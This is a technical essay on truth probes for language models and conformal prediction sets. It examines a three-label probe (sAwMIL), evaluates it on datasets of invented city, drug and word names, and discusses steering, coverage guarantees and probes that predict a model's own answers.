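The band contains statements that the probe can't clearly place on one side of its boundary. A statement can be unusual in other ways and still get a definite label. Suppose a statement has a probe score of 40, when no calibration statement scored beyond 2.6 on its correct side. All 19 calibration statements have a nonconformity score at least as large as this statement's score for "true", so the p-value for "true" is 20/20, or 1. The p-value for "false" is 0.05, and the label set is {true}. The unusually high score doesn't count against "true" because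 only a low score can.

A two-sided nonconformity score, such as the distance between s and the average s of statements with the candidate label, would fix this problem. A statement with s = 40 would then fit neither label and get the empty set. But no nonconformity score that depends only on s can distinguish the invented-city activation (2, 50, 0.5) from the Latvia statement, because both have s = 1.0.

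The mean-difference probe's result on invented cities shows that an undecided band is a poor detector of statements about things the model has never encountered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad concluded from the same result that the probe relies on spurious proxies, because a probe that had captured truth should have left those statements in the empty band. They may be right, but the result does not establish this. Training pushes true and false statements apart without constraining other statements, so a probe could track truth well among statements that have a truth value and still give the others high or low scores.

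### Size without power

The coverage guarantee can't help here, because "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" has no correct label among "true" and "false".

Statisticians similarly distinguish between a test's size, which is how often it rejects a correct hypothesis, and its power, which is how often it rejects a wrong one. A conformal p-value tests the hypothesis that the new statement comes from the same source as the calibration statements and has the candidate label. Rejecting this hypothesis when the p-value is at most α keeps the size at or below α for any probe and any data, but doesn't guarantee any level of power. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) defines power as the share of outliers, inputs from none of the training classes, that get an empty set.

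For the more accurate invented probe, with its empty band at |s| < 0.72, power depends entirely on how statements with no truth value happen to score:

| Scores of statements with no truth value | Share left undecided |
|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 53% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 5 | 11% |
| Same distribution as true statements | 10% |

Coverage of true and false statements is 90% in every row, so a user who checked only coverage could not tell the three situations apart. With the less accurate probe, whose band contains both labels, a strange statement ends up undecided only if both tests fail to reject. The abstention therefore doesn't show that the probe has detected anything.

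One can measure power directly with labelled examples of strange statements. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) does this, using the abstention rate on outliers as a performance measure. Guan and Tibshirani also estimate power from unlabelled data. Suppose 300 of 1,000 new statements get empty sets, and 700 of the 1,000 are ordinary true or false statements, which get empty sets 10% of the time. The ordinary statements then account for 70 of the empty sets. The remaining 230 empty sets come from the other 300 statements, which are strange, so the estimated power is about 77%.

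The figure of 700 is hard to find. To estimate it, Guan and Tibshirani look for regions that contain no outliers. If such a region contains 80% of known true statements, no false ones and 28% of the new statements, then true statements make up 35% of the new batch. The method assumes that such regions exist. This looks doubtful for truth probes, at least when the regions are ranges of the probe's score, since many statements about invented cities scored just like ordinary ones.

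### Scores based on density

A nonconformity score can instead measure how rare an activation is among statements with a given label. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018) developed such a method for images in *Cautious Deep Learning*. For each class y, they estimate the density p(x | y), which describes how common an input x is within that class. They then set a density threshold that a share 1 − α of the class's held-out examples reach, and include the class in the prediction set if the new input's density also reaches that threshold.

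Most classifiers estimate p(y | x) instead, the probability of a label given the input. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

Dividing by p(x) removes the information about how rare the input is. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, and some activation has a density of 10⁻⁹ among true statements and 10⁻¹² among false ones. The activation is very unusual for both, so a density score would exclude both labels, yet the probability of "true" is 0.999.

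With this kind of score, an empty set does indicate an unusual input, and an input where the classes overlap can get both labels at the same error level. Hechtlinger and colleagues add that scores based on p(y | x) tend to give empty sets when all classes are equally likely, even though the set should then contain every label.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using 2,048 numbers from a neural network to represent each image. At α = 0.01, the method gave the empty set to all 100 images of random noise. At α = 0.5, it also gave the empty set to all 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock, while an ordinary classifier gave 7 of them a probability above 50% for some category, such as "Ant" or "Poncho". The noise result is stronger evidence because about a quarter of ordinary test images also got the empty set at α = 0.5.

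A second test used two labels, as a truth probe does. A network trained to recognise gender in one collection of celebrity photographs was 96.3% accurate on new photographs from that collection and 57.7% accurate on a collection prepared differently. On the first collection, almost all of the density method's misses were empty sets, as expected from an accurate classifier. On the second, a low α gave many photographs both labels and a high α gave many the empty set. Even with a density score, the method may therefore fail to flag unfamiliar data when the user asks for high coverage (a low α).

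Density scores also have a drawback, which Guan and Tibshirani show in a simulation. Each input had ten numbers, and two classes differed only in the first. The outliers had the same first number as class 1 on average, but an unusual second number. Separating the classes didn't require the second number, so a classifier trained to do that could miss the outliers. The activation (2, 50, 0.5) is the same kind of case. Guan and Tibshirani trained on 1,000 examples, set α to 0.05, and tested three conformal scores on 1,500 inputs, a third of them outliers.

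| Score | Outliers with an empty set | Ordinary inputs with only the correct label | Coverage, class 1 and class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density within each class | 46% | 57% | 96%, 97% |
| Class probability | 20% | 94% | 94%, 95% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% | 96%, 97% |

Coverage hardly differs between the rows, while the share of outliers detected ranges from 20% to 84%. The density score detected more than twice as many outliers as the class-probability score, but it often failed to distinguish the two classes because it uses all ten numbers, nine of which are irrelevant to the class. This problem could easily be worse for activations with 4,096 numbers.

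For each class, Guan and Tibshirani's method, BCOPS, trains a classifier to tell that class's examples from a batch of unlabelled new inputs, and uses the classifier's output as the conformal score. If the batch contains outliers, the classifier learns what distinguishes them. To preserve the coverage guarantee, BCOPS splits both datasets in half and scores each input with a classifier trained on the other half. The main limitation is that the method needs a batch of new inputs that already contains the outliers.

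The ranking in the table does not hold on every dataset. When Guan and Tibshirani trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 5 and tested on all ten, BCOPS again did best on the unfamiliar digits, but class-probability scores beat density scores. The features that separate a 2 from a 5 apparently also help to recognise that a 7 is neither. Experiments would have to show whether the features that separate true from false also help to recognise statements that are neither, but the mean-difference probe's result on invented cities suggests they may not.

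Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues encountered the drawback of such scores with a simpler one, the distance to the nearest training example with the same label. On a small dataset about whether chemicals biodegrade, at most about 40% of the prediction sets contained a single label, whatever the error level.

For truth probes, an unusual activation is also an unreliable sign that a statement has no truth value. A density score could return the empty set for a true statement with an unfamiliar topic or wording. It would not return the empty set for a statement about an invented city if the model's activation for that statement looked ordinary.

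### A third label

A more direct approach is to train the probe on statements that it should recognise as neither true nor false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a third label, "neither", for statements that the model's knowledge doesn't sufficiently support or contradict. Their examples are statements about invented cities, medicines and words. The statement about Staakess now has a correct label, "neither", so the coverage guarantee applies to it. If the researcher calibrates each label separately, a share of at least 1 − α of such statements will get a set that includes "neither".

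The guarantee covers only statements from the same source as the calibration statements. Questions and matters of taste may also lack a truth value, but a probe whose only examples of such statements use invented names may or may not detect them, so low power is again a concern.

Three labels give eight possible sets. Three of these are singletons, including {neither}, which is a definite answer and can be wrong. The empty set and any set with two or three labels are undecided.

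The three-label probe assigns each label a probability, and the nonconformity score of a label depends on how far it is ahead of its strongest rival:

(1 − (probability of the label − highest probability among the other labels)) / 2

Suppose the probe gives the Staakess statement probabilities of 0.05 for "true", 0.05 for "false" and 0.90 for "neither". The nonconformity score of "neither" is (1 − 0.85)/2 = 0.075, and the other two labels each score 0.925. With a threshold of 0.4, the set is {neither}. If a statement about a little-known real town instead gets probabilities of 0.48, 0.10 and 0.42, "true" scores 0.47, "false" 0.69 and "neither" 0.53. The set is then empty at a threshold of 0.4 and {true, neither} at 0.55. Both results are undecided, but this does not mean that the statement has no truth value.

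The leading label scores at most 0.5, and the other labels score at least 0.5. If all labels share one threshold below 0.5, no set has more than one label, and if the threshold is above 0.5, no set is empty. As with two labels, an empty set means that the statement was a close call. An activation unlike anything in the training data can still give one label a large lead, in which case the statement gets a definite answer. With a different score, empty sets and sets with several labels can occur side by side, as in a three-class example from Sadinle and colleagues that uses thresholds on plain probabilities.

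The difference between {neither} and undecided also affects comparisons between probes. To put two-label probes on the same scale as their own, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count every undecided output of a two-label probe as the answer "neither". A two-label probe could not otherwise give that answer, but the conversion penalises accurate probes. In the invented example, the probe with 2.3% errors leaves about 10% of true and false statements undecided because α is 0.1, and the comparison would count all of these as mistakes. The conversion does not account for the opposite mistake, in which a two-label probe calls a statement about an invented place true or false.

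## A probe trained on three labels and how it was tested

sAwMIL, short for Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning, is the probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built to label statements true, false or neither. It has two other features that the usual truth probe lacks: it trains on every token of a statement, and it ends with a conformal step. All three features could affect the test results, so it matters which comparisons separate them.

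### Training on every token

A probe that reads only the last token depends on the model carrying information about the whole statement to that token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", the activations before "Latvia" can't show whether the statement is true, because each depends only on its own token and earlier ones. The full stop comes right after "Latvia", so a probe that reads it works well here. In longer text, the claim may end well before the last token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran a mean-difference probe over a false statement followed by a question. Its output was 0.39 at the full stop, which correctly classifies the statement as false, but rose to 0.95 at the question mark, which classifies it as true.

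sAwMIL instead treats a statement as a bag of activations, one for each token. Multiple-instance learning is a family of methods for data in which the bags have labels but the items inside them do not. A positive bag contains at least one positive item, and a negative bag contains none. For a probe that detects truth, the true statements are the positive bags, and the false and neither statements are the negative ones. Training has three stages, and apart from one change in the second, they follow a method that Bunescu and Mooney published in 2007.

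The first stage fits a support vector machine with a different requirement for each kind of bag. Every token in a negative bag should score −1 or lower. In a positive bag nobody knows which token matters, so the requirement applies to the average score of its n tokens, which should be at least

(2 − n)/n.

This is the average when one token scores 1 and all the others score −1, which is −0.8 for a statement with ten tokens. Statements may violate these requirements, but each violation adds a penalty. The fit balances the total penalty against the length of the direction vector, as in an ordinary support vector machine.

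In the second stage, the fitted machine scores all tokens from the positive bags, and the highest-scoring ones become positive examples, in a share set by η. With 2,000 true statements of ten tokens each and η = 0.1, the cut-off would be the 2,000th highest of 20,000 scores. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add the requirement that a positive token belong to the part of the sentence that settles the claim, here "Latvia" and the full stop, so a high-scoring "city" becomes a negative example.

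The third stage trains an ordinary linear support vector machine on the relabelled tokens, without grouping them into bags. This gives a direction and a bias, as with any other linear probe.

Someone has to mark where the decisive part of each training sentence begins. This is easy when every sentence follows a template, but would take much more work with ordinary prose. The trained probe doesn't need these marks because it can score every token in a new sentence and use the highest score.

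### From three scores to a label set

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train three such probes. One separates true statements from all others, one does the same for false statements, and one for neither. Each score then gets its own scale and offset, fitted by regression, to give a number z for each label. The softmax function turns the three numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(label) = exp(z for that label) / sum of exp(z) over all three labels.

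Suppose a city statement has z = 2.0 for "true", 0.5 for "false" and −1.0 for "neither". The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, so the probabilities are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. A label's nonconformity score is (1 − its lead)/2, where its lead is its probability minus the highest probability among the other labels. "True" has a lead of 0.61 and scores 0.19. "False" has a lead of −0.61 and scores 0.81, and "neither" scores 0.87.

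The city dataset has 1,398 calibration statements. If 350 of them have nonconformity scores of at least 0.19, the conformal p-value of "true" is 351/1,399, or 0.25. If 20 have scores of at least 0.81 and 12 have scores of at least 0.87, the p-values of the other two labels are 0.015 and 0.009. The study uses an error level of α = 0.1 throughout, and only "true" has a p-value above it, so the label set is {true}.

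In the published procedure, all three labels share one threshold, so the 90% coverage is an average over them. On cities with Llama-3-8B, sAwMIL gave the correct single label to 87% of true statements, 85% of false ones and practically all the neither statements. The probe makes so few errors on cities that no prediction set contains more than one label, so these figures are also the coverage for each label. Their average, weighted by how common each label is, is 89%, close to the 90% target. True and false statements fall short of 90% because the neither statements are so easy to label. Calibrating each label separately would correct this.

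### Cities, drugs and words

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote three new datasets, partly to reduce the risk that the models had seen the sentences in training.

| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of a neither statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
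| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

About half of the statements in each cell contain "not". The 1,400 city names come from the GeoNames database, and each city has at least 30,000 inhabitants. Half are the largest cities, and the rest are a random selection. The drugs come from DrugBank, which describes what each drug treats in free text. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept a disease only if two language-processing tools both identified it as one, and dropped drugs and diseases whose names don't occur in common collections of text. The word statements use only nouns, taken from a dictionary database.

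A program invents the names for the "neither" statements. It splits real names into overlapping groups of three letters (two for country names) and counts how often each group follows another. When it builds a new name, it picks each next group in proportion to these counts, so a group that came next in three of four cases is picked with probability 3/4.

Some of these names turned out to be real, so they had to be filtered. A check against GeoNames reduced 500 generated city names to 310, and a web search that also removed names within a letter or two of a real city reduced them to 219. Similar checks reduced 250 country names to 138, 500 drug names to 243 and 200 disease names to 131. For the word dataset, checks against dictionaries and word lists left 3,305 of 4,000 invented words. The program then paired the invented names at random.

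About 55% of each dataset is for training, 20% for calibration and 25% for testing. A statement and its negation always go into the same part. Otherwise the probe could train on "Riga is in Latvia" and be tested on "Riga is not in Latvia".

However, this rule applies to pairs of names, so a single name can still appear in more than one part. The city dataset has 876 affirmative neither statements and 219 invented cities, or four statements for each city. If the pairs were split at random among the three parts, about nine in ten test statements about an invented city would mention a city that also appears in training. A probe could then do well partly by recognising those names. Name recognition can't be the whole explanation, because a sAwMIL probe trained only on word definitions also did well on cities, whose names were not in its training data. But the overlap may somewhat inflate the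 within-dataset results for neither statements.

The 16 models come from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and have between 3 and 15 billion parameters. Seven are base models, trained only to continue text, and nine are chat models, including two versions of Llama with extra biomedical training.

### What two-label probes do with invented cities

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared sAwMIL with three probes trained only on true and false statements: the mean-difference probe, the truth-and-polarity probe, and supervised PCA, which compresses the activations to a few directions before fitting a logistic regression. All three use the last token's activations and have a conformal step at α = 0.1. If they work as intended, statements about invented cities should fall in the undecided band around the boundary.

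Mostly they don't. These are the results for such statements with Llama-3-8B:

| Probe | Labelled true | Labelled false | Undecided, or labelled neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Truth and polarity | 2% | 98% | 1% |
| Supervised PCA | 70% | 12% | 19% |
| sAwMIL | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The mean-difference probe left 17% of the statements about invented cities undecided, which is only a modest improvement on the 8% of true statements it left undecided because of the error level. More strikingly, two of the probes label most of the statements about invented cities true and the third labels nearly all of them false, although all three read activations from the same model.

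The share left undecided varies a lot between models. For the mean-difference probe, it was 42% with one of the biomedical Llamas and 2% with the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. On the same task, sAwMIL labelled at least 98% of the "neither" statements correctly with every model.

### The comparison in numbers

To summarise performance on all three labels, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It compares the number of correct answers with the number that would be expected by chance, given how often each label occurs and how often the probe uses it. For s statements with c correct answers, where label k is correct for t_k statements and the probe gives it to p_k statements,

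MCC = (c·s − Σ p_k t_k) / √((s² − Σ p_k²)(s² − Σ t_k²)).

A perfect MCC is 1 and chance is 0. A probe that labelled every true and false city statement correctly, but also labelled every statement about an invented city false, would be right 76% of the time and have an MCC of 0.68. On the word definitions, where 41% of statements are neither true nor false, its MCC would be 0.56. So a two-label probe can separate true statements from false ones perfectly, as it was trained to do, and still get a mediocre MCC. It can only do better by leaving statements with invented names undecided, because the comparison counts "undecided" as "neither" for two-label probes.

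The following table averages the results over the models, with each probe at its best layer.

| Method | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Mean difference, conformal | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Truth and polarity, conformal | 0.67 | about 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Supervised PCA, conformal | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Three-label support vector machine, last token | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
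| sAwMIL, answering every statement | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| sAwMIL, conformal, undecided statements left out | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The two-label probes had some good results that their averages don't show. The truth-and-polarity probe reached an MCC of 0.95 on cities with one biomedical Llama, which is possible only if it left most of the invented cities undecided. But the published breakdown of its answers for that model shows only 12% of the invented cities undecided, which gives an MCC of about 0.58. The two figures must come from different layers or different calculations. The discrepancy doesn't affect the general pattern, but it is a reason to be cautious about the result for any single model.

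Prompting means asking the model itself for a label. Each prompt contained the statement and six numbered options, and the label came from the probabilities that the model gave to the option numbers. Two of the options were included only to detect models that weren't following the instructions. Results varied widely between models. The chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B reached 0.82 on cities, better than any of the two-label probes on the same model, whereas the base version of Mistral-7B never gave a usable answer. Many models also strongly favoured one label. For example, one of the biomedical Llamas labelled 95% of the statements containing invented words as false. Small changes to the wording or order of the options sometimes changed the results considerably, so the averages for prompting depend as much on these particular prompts as on the models.

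### What the third label adds

Most of the difference between sAwMIL and the two-label probes comes from the third label. The best evidence is the three-label support vector machine, which reads only the last token, as the two-label probes do, and has no conformal step. Its MCC is still 0.25 higher than that of the best two-label probe on cities and more than twice as high on words.

None of the two-label probes was a support vector machine, so part of the gain could come from the different method of finding the direction. The breakdown of the answers suggests that this part is small. On drug statements with Llama-3-8B, sAwMIL labelled 9% of the true statements false and 11% of the false ones true, compared with 12% and 11% for the mean-difference probe. Supervised PCA labelled 84% of the true statements and 85% of the false ones correctly. sAwMIL labelled 78% and 77% correctly and left more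 undecided.

Training on a third label thus seems to do little to help a probe separate true statements from false ones. The improvement is in how it handles "neither" statements, which a probe can learn to recognise when it has examples of them. This ability is useful, but the two-label probes never had such examples, so the gap in MCC is less surprising than it looks.

### What the other tokens add

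When both probes must label every statement, the three-label support vector machine scores slightly higher than sAwMIL on all three datasets (0.97 to 0.96, 0.82 to 0.79 and 0.89 to 0.87). Training on all tokens therefore brings no gain when the last token is known to be a good one to probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe the two probes as comparable in this setting.

The gain appears when the probe has to score the whole sentence. In a second round of tests, every probe scored all the tokens and the highest score decided the label. The support vector machine's average MCC fell to 0.49 on cities, 0.41 on drugs and 0.54 on words. The mean-difference probe dropped almost to chance, often labelling every statement true because some early token nearly always had a high score. The results for sAwMIL hardly changed, and it did better than the support vector machine with every model on every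 dataset.

This test favours sAwMIL, whose training includes words like "the" and "city" as negative examples, while the other probes were trained only on final tokens. The test is still relevant, even if nobody would use a last-token probe this way, because someone checking a paragraph of ordinary text doesn't know where the claims are and has to do something like this. A probe that doesn't label "The city of" as true or false has an advantage there. However, sAwMIL was tested only on single sentences whose claim ends at the full stop, apart from a few worked examples with extra text around the statement.

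### What the conformal step adds

The last two rows of the table show the effect of the conformal step on sAwMIL. MCC rises from 0.96 to 0.99 on cities, from 0.79 to 0.87 on drugs and from 0.87 to 0.89 on words. The probe's scores are the same in both rows, but MCC rises because the last row leaves out the undecided statements, where the leading label is only slightly ahead.

Leaving undecided statements out of sAwMIL's score is reasonable, since abstaining is meant to make the remaining answers more reliable, but it makes the published comparison uneven. For a two-label probe, an undecided statement still counts as the answer "neither". The three-label support vector machine can't abstain, so its hardest statements always count.

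On cities and drugs, the conformal version of sAwMIL has a higher MCC than the support vector machine at the last token, and on words the two are level. Without the conformal step, sAwMIL is slightly behind on all three, so its lead comes from abstaining. A fairer test would add the same step to the support vector machine, which would be simple because it also produces a probability for each of the three labels. Its MCC on the statements it still labelled would very probably rise too.

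In this probe, the conformal step also does little to identify statements labelled "neither". The third label already does that, and only a few of these statements end up undecided. The step adds the coverage guarantee and a way to withhold doubtful answers, mostly about true and false statements.

### How the choice of layer affects the results

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained probes at many layers of each model and reported the layer with the highest MCC on the test statements. They don't describe a separate set of statements for choosing the layer. The reported MCC is therefore somewhat too high, because picking the highest of many scores favours layers that scored well partly by chance.

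The 95% confidence intervals for drugs extend about 0.02 either side of the reported MCC, so the standard error is about 0.01. If 32 layers were equally good and their errors were unrelated, the best layer's MCC would on average exceed its true value by about two standard errors, or 0.02. Layers of one model make similar errors, so the bias from picking the best layer is probably smaller. It can't explain a gap of 0.25 or more between two-label and three-label probes, but it is as large as most of the differences between sAwMIL and the three-label support vector machine.

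Choosing the layer with the highest MCC also affects the coverage guarantee, because the choice depends on the calibration statements. For the conformal version of sAwMIL, the calibration set determines which statements are left undecided, and the MCC excludes those. A layer whose threshold happens to be too strict leaves more statements undecided and tends to get a higher MCC on the rest, so the choice can favour layers with too little coverage.

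The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the reported layers, but coverage should still be close to 90%. With 1,398 calibration statements, even always picking the layer with the lowest coverage out of 32 unrelated layers would reduce coverage by only about 1.7 percentage points on average.

### Steering the model along the probe's direction

A probe can classify statements well from information that the model does not use. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore tested whether the model uses a probe's direction by shifting activations along it and measuring how the model's predictions changed.

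They gave the model an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activation of its last token along the direction, once forwards and once backwards. They recorded how each shift changed the log-probability of the correct continuation, "Latvia", and of a random continuation of the same length. For example, if the forward shift changes the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.6 and the backward shift changes it by −0.4, the difference is 1.0. If the difference for the random continuation is 0.3, the effect specific to the correct answer is 0.7. The subtraction matters because a large enough shift changes the probabilities of all words.

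The scores of different probes have different scales, so the size of the shift was one or three standard deviations of the probe's own scores. The effects are also in units of the variation left unexplained. With the larger shift, the results over all 48 combinations of model and dataset were:

| Direction | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval | Combinations with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
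| sAwMIL, true against the rest | 0.439 | 0.357–0.520 | 41 |
| Truth and polarity | 0.411 | 0.332–0.491 | 40 |
| Support vector machine, true against the rest | 0.334 | 0.267–0.402 | 34 |
| Mean difference | 0.155 | 0.116–0.193 | 24 |

sAwMIL and the truth-and-polarity probe are too close to rank. The latter has a direction that influences the model about as much, even though it mislabels most statements about invented cities. An effect on the model's predictions is evidently no sign that a probe will handle neither statements well.

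The weak result for the mean-difference probe is surprising because in Marks and Tegmark's experiments its direction changed the model's answers far more than the logistic probe's direction did. However, Marks and Tegmark changed the activations of complete statements and measured whether the model then judged them true. This test shifts the activations before the statement is complete and measures the probability of a word. A direction could affect how the model judges a statement without having much influence on how it completes one.

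The pooled effect is also an absolute value, so a direction counts as effective whether moving towards "true" makes "Latvia" specifically more likely or less likely. The results are good evidence that the model's predictions depend on these directions, but they don't establish that pushing a model's activations towards "true" would reliably make it more truthful.

### The angle between true and false

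With a two-label probe, the direction for "false" is exactly the opposite of the direction for "true". sAwMIL learns the two separately, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that they are not opposites. They measured this with the effective rank, which is 1 if two vectors lie on a single line and 2 if they are perpendicular and equally long. It averaged 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the three-label support vector machine. For vectors of equal length, under the usual definition of effective rank, these values correspond to angles of about 120 and 145 degrees, compared with 180 for exact opposites.

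They conclude that models encode truth and falsehood as related but distinct signals. The angle probably doesn't support this, because training each label against the rest can produce the same angle even when truth and falsehood are perfect opposites.

An example with two numbers per activation shows why. The true statements are at (1, 0), the false ones at (−1, 0) and those labelled neither at (0, 1). The true and false statements lie on one line, on opposite sides of zero. A support vector machine that separates true statements from the other two groups has the direction (1, −1), because it has to point away from the statements labelled neither as well as the false ones. The machine for false statements has the direction (−1, −1) for the same reason. The dot product of these two directions is 0, so they are perpendicular.

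The angle therefore depends on where the "neither" statements lie. For sAwMIL, it also depends on the many tokens, such as "the" and "city", that serve as negative examples for both probes. Those tokens may be why sAwMIL's directions are further from opposite than the support vector machine's. Bürger and colleagues found two directions for affirmative and negated statements, which are better evidence that a single axis isn't enough because they don't depend on a third group.

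Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, study this kind of dependence directly. They train a linear probe to separate true statements from all others, then change the definition of truth and measure how far the probe's boundary moves. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad co-wrote the study, so it extends their work but isn't an independent replication.

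### The range of the tests

All the statements are short English sentences that relate two things, such as a city and a country, and every negation uses "not". The three datasets contain no compound claims such as "Riga is the capital of Latvia and lies on the Baltic coast", whose two parts could differ in truth value. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad chose simple statements so that each would have a clear truth value regardless of context. The results therefore give little evidence of how the probe would perform on the kind of text that models usually write.

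The models are also small and date from February to September 2024. Much larger models might represent these distinctions differently. The study includes no closed models, whose activations outsiders can't read, and it doesn't test multi-turn conversations or text written to mislead the probe.

With sAwMIL answering every statement, MCC on the drugs dataset was between 0.76 and 0.83 for 15 of the models but only 0.68 for the chat version of Gemma-7B. This dataset was the hardest overall, and in nearly all its errors the probe confused true with false. The probe may be at fault, but the model may also have learned something false about the drug, or nothing at all, in which case the "correct" label doesn't reflect what the model has learned.

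## Whether the labels describe the model's knowledge

The coverage guarantee concerns the labels in the calibration set, which record facts about the world. But people who use truth probes often want to know which statements the model represents as true.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false. But if Bissau never appeared in the model's training data, the model has no basis for treating the statement as true or false, so the label that describes its knowledge is "neither".

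### True, false and neither for a model

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define the three labels relative to K, the knowledge that a model acquires in training. For a statement φ with the negation ¬φ,

- φ is true for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ,
- φ is false for the model if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ,
- φ is neither if both probabilities fall short of their thresholds.

The thresholds ζ and ξ can be any numbers above 0 and up to 1. With both at 0.9, a statement counts as true for the model if what the model has learned supports it to a degree of at least 0.9.

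If P is an ordinary probability, the definitions give an odd result for a statement like "The city of Staakess is located in Latvia". Someone who has never heard of Staakess and considers 200 countries equally likely would give the statement a probability of 0.005 and its negation 0.995, so the definitions would make it false rather than neither. For "neither" to apply, P has to measure something like the amount of evidence for a claim, which can be low for both a claim and its negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad seem to have this in mind, because they reject the assumption that the two values must add up to 1. But the true and false labels in their datasets come from databases, and the "neither" labels from how the statements were made, so none of the labels are based on such a measure.

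### How much of the coverage carries over

Suppose that the world label and the model's own label differ on a share m of statements. If a prediction set lacks the model's label, there are two possibilities. Either the two labels differ, which happens with probability m, or they are the same and the set lacks the world label too, which happens with probability at most α. Adding these up, the set lacks the model's label with probability at most α + m, so it contains that label with probability at least

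1 − α − m.

With α = 0.10 and m = 0.15, the guarantee for the model's own label is 75% instead of 90%.

The actual figure could be much higher. For example, the world label and the model's label might differ on 150 of 1,000 statements, with 100 sets lacking the world label. In the worst case, all 100 misses fall on statements where the labels agree, and the sets for the 150 disputed statements contain only the world label. The model's label is then in 750 sets. In the best case, the probe follows the model, and all 100 misses fall on disputed statements whose sets contain only the model's label. The sets for the other 50 disputed statements contain both labels, and the model's label is in all 1,000 sets. Measured coverage of the world label is 90% in both cases.

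A two-label probe cannot achieve the best case if the model lacks the knowledge to judge some statements. The model's label for those statements is "neither", which the probe's sets never contain. If the model lacks this knowledge for all 150 disputed statements, at most 85% of the sets can contain its label.

The share m is unobserved, because measuring it would require the model's own label for each statement, which the probe was supposed to provide. Asking the model is an imperfect substitute, since its answers in the prompting experiments depended on the wording and order of the options. The share is also likely to vary by topic and to be higher for little-known drugs than for capital cities.

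Statisticians have studied a similar problem, in which the calibration labels contain errors but the sets should cover the clean labels. Here, the model's own labels correspond to the clean labels, and the world labels correspond to the noisy ones. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) proves that coverage of the clean labels still holds in some simplified settings. Random errors put badly fitting labels into the calibration set, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger than necessary. However, *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that, in general, label errors can push coverage either above or below the target.

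*Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the threshold that clean labels would have given, assuming that the noise level is known and that, for a given clean label, errors don't depend on the input. A truth probe probably meets neither condition, since m is unknown and disagreements are likely to cluster on obscure subjects.

### Predicting what the model will do

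Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, avoid the mismatch by using labels that describe the model. They prompt Llama-3.1-8B to explain its reasoning and then answer a multiple-choice question. Before the model writes anything, a linear probe uses the layer 18 activation of the prompt's last token to predict which option the model will choose. The label is the option the model actually chooses, whether or not it is correct, so m is zero by construction.

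Their probe uses a different rule for abstaining than prediction sets do. On a validation set, they look for the lowest threshold at which the probe is right on at least 90% of the questions where its top probability reaches that threshold. Suppose the probe is right on 170 of the 200 questions that reach 0.7 (85%) and on 110 of the 120 that reach 0.8 (92%). Then 0.7 is too low, but 0.8 is high enough. Below the threshold, the probe makes no prediction and the model answers as usual. If no threshold meets the 90% requirement, the probe never predicts.

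Ashok and May cite the standard conformal guarantee, but its proof doesn't apply to this rule, because the rule targets the accuracy of the probe's definite answers, which ordinary coverage does not control. The rule also chooses the lowest threshold that passes, which makes it more likely to pick one that passed by luck. The 90% is therefore a target rather than a guarantee, and in one of their experiments the accuracy of the definite answers was as low as 84%.

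Ashok and May tested the method on 27 datasets covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topics, toxic language and fact verification. When the probe was confident, they used its prediction as the final answer and skipped the written reasoning. This reduced the computation needed to run the model by 65% on average. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on average and never fell by more than 1.4 points. They found that the probe tended to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model would have got wrong, so these errors did little harm. With probes trained and calibrated only on other datasets for the same kind of task, computation fell by 81% and accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points.

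The same approach can predict other behaviour, though often for only a few inputs. For malicious and harmless requests, the probe made a definite prediction 83% of the time about whether the model would refuse. For two sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, the figures were 44% and 15%. Over 90% of these predictions were right. It was much harder to predict whether the model would express low confidence, and the probe made definite predictions for only about 4% of inputs.

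The probe performed close to chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. So activations that reveal which option the model will choose may not reveal whether that option is right. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can use only knowledge that the activations already encode well. If so, a truth probe will often agree with the model where the model is mistaken, and the coverage of the model's own label would be well above the worst case.

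However, a model's behaviour can differ from its beliefs. It might choose an option because of the examples in its prompt, or refuse a question that it could answer. Ashok and May's labels are easy to check because they concern the model's behaviour, which is a narrower matter than what it holds true.

### Missing knowledge or unfamiliar names

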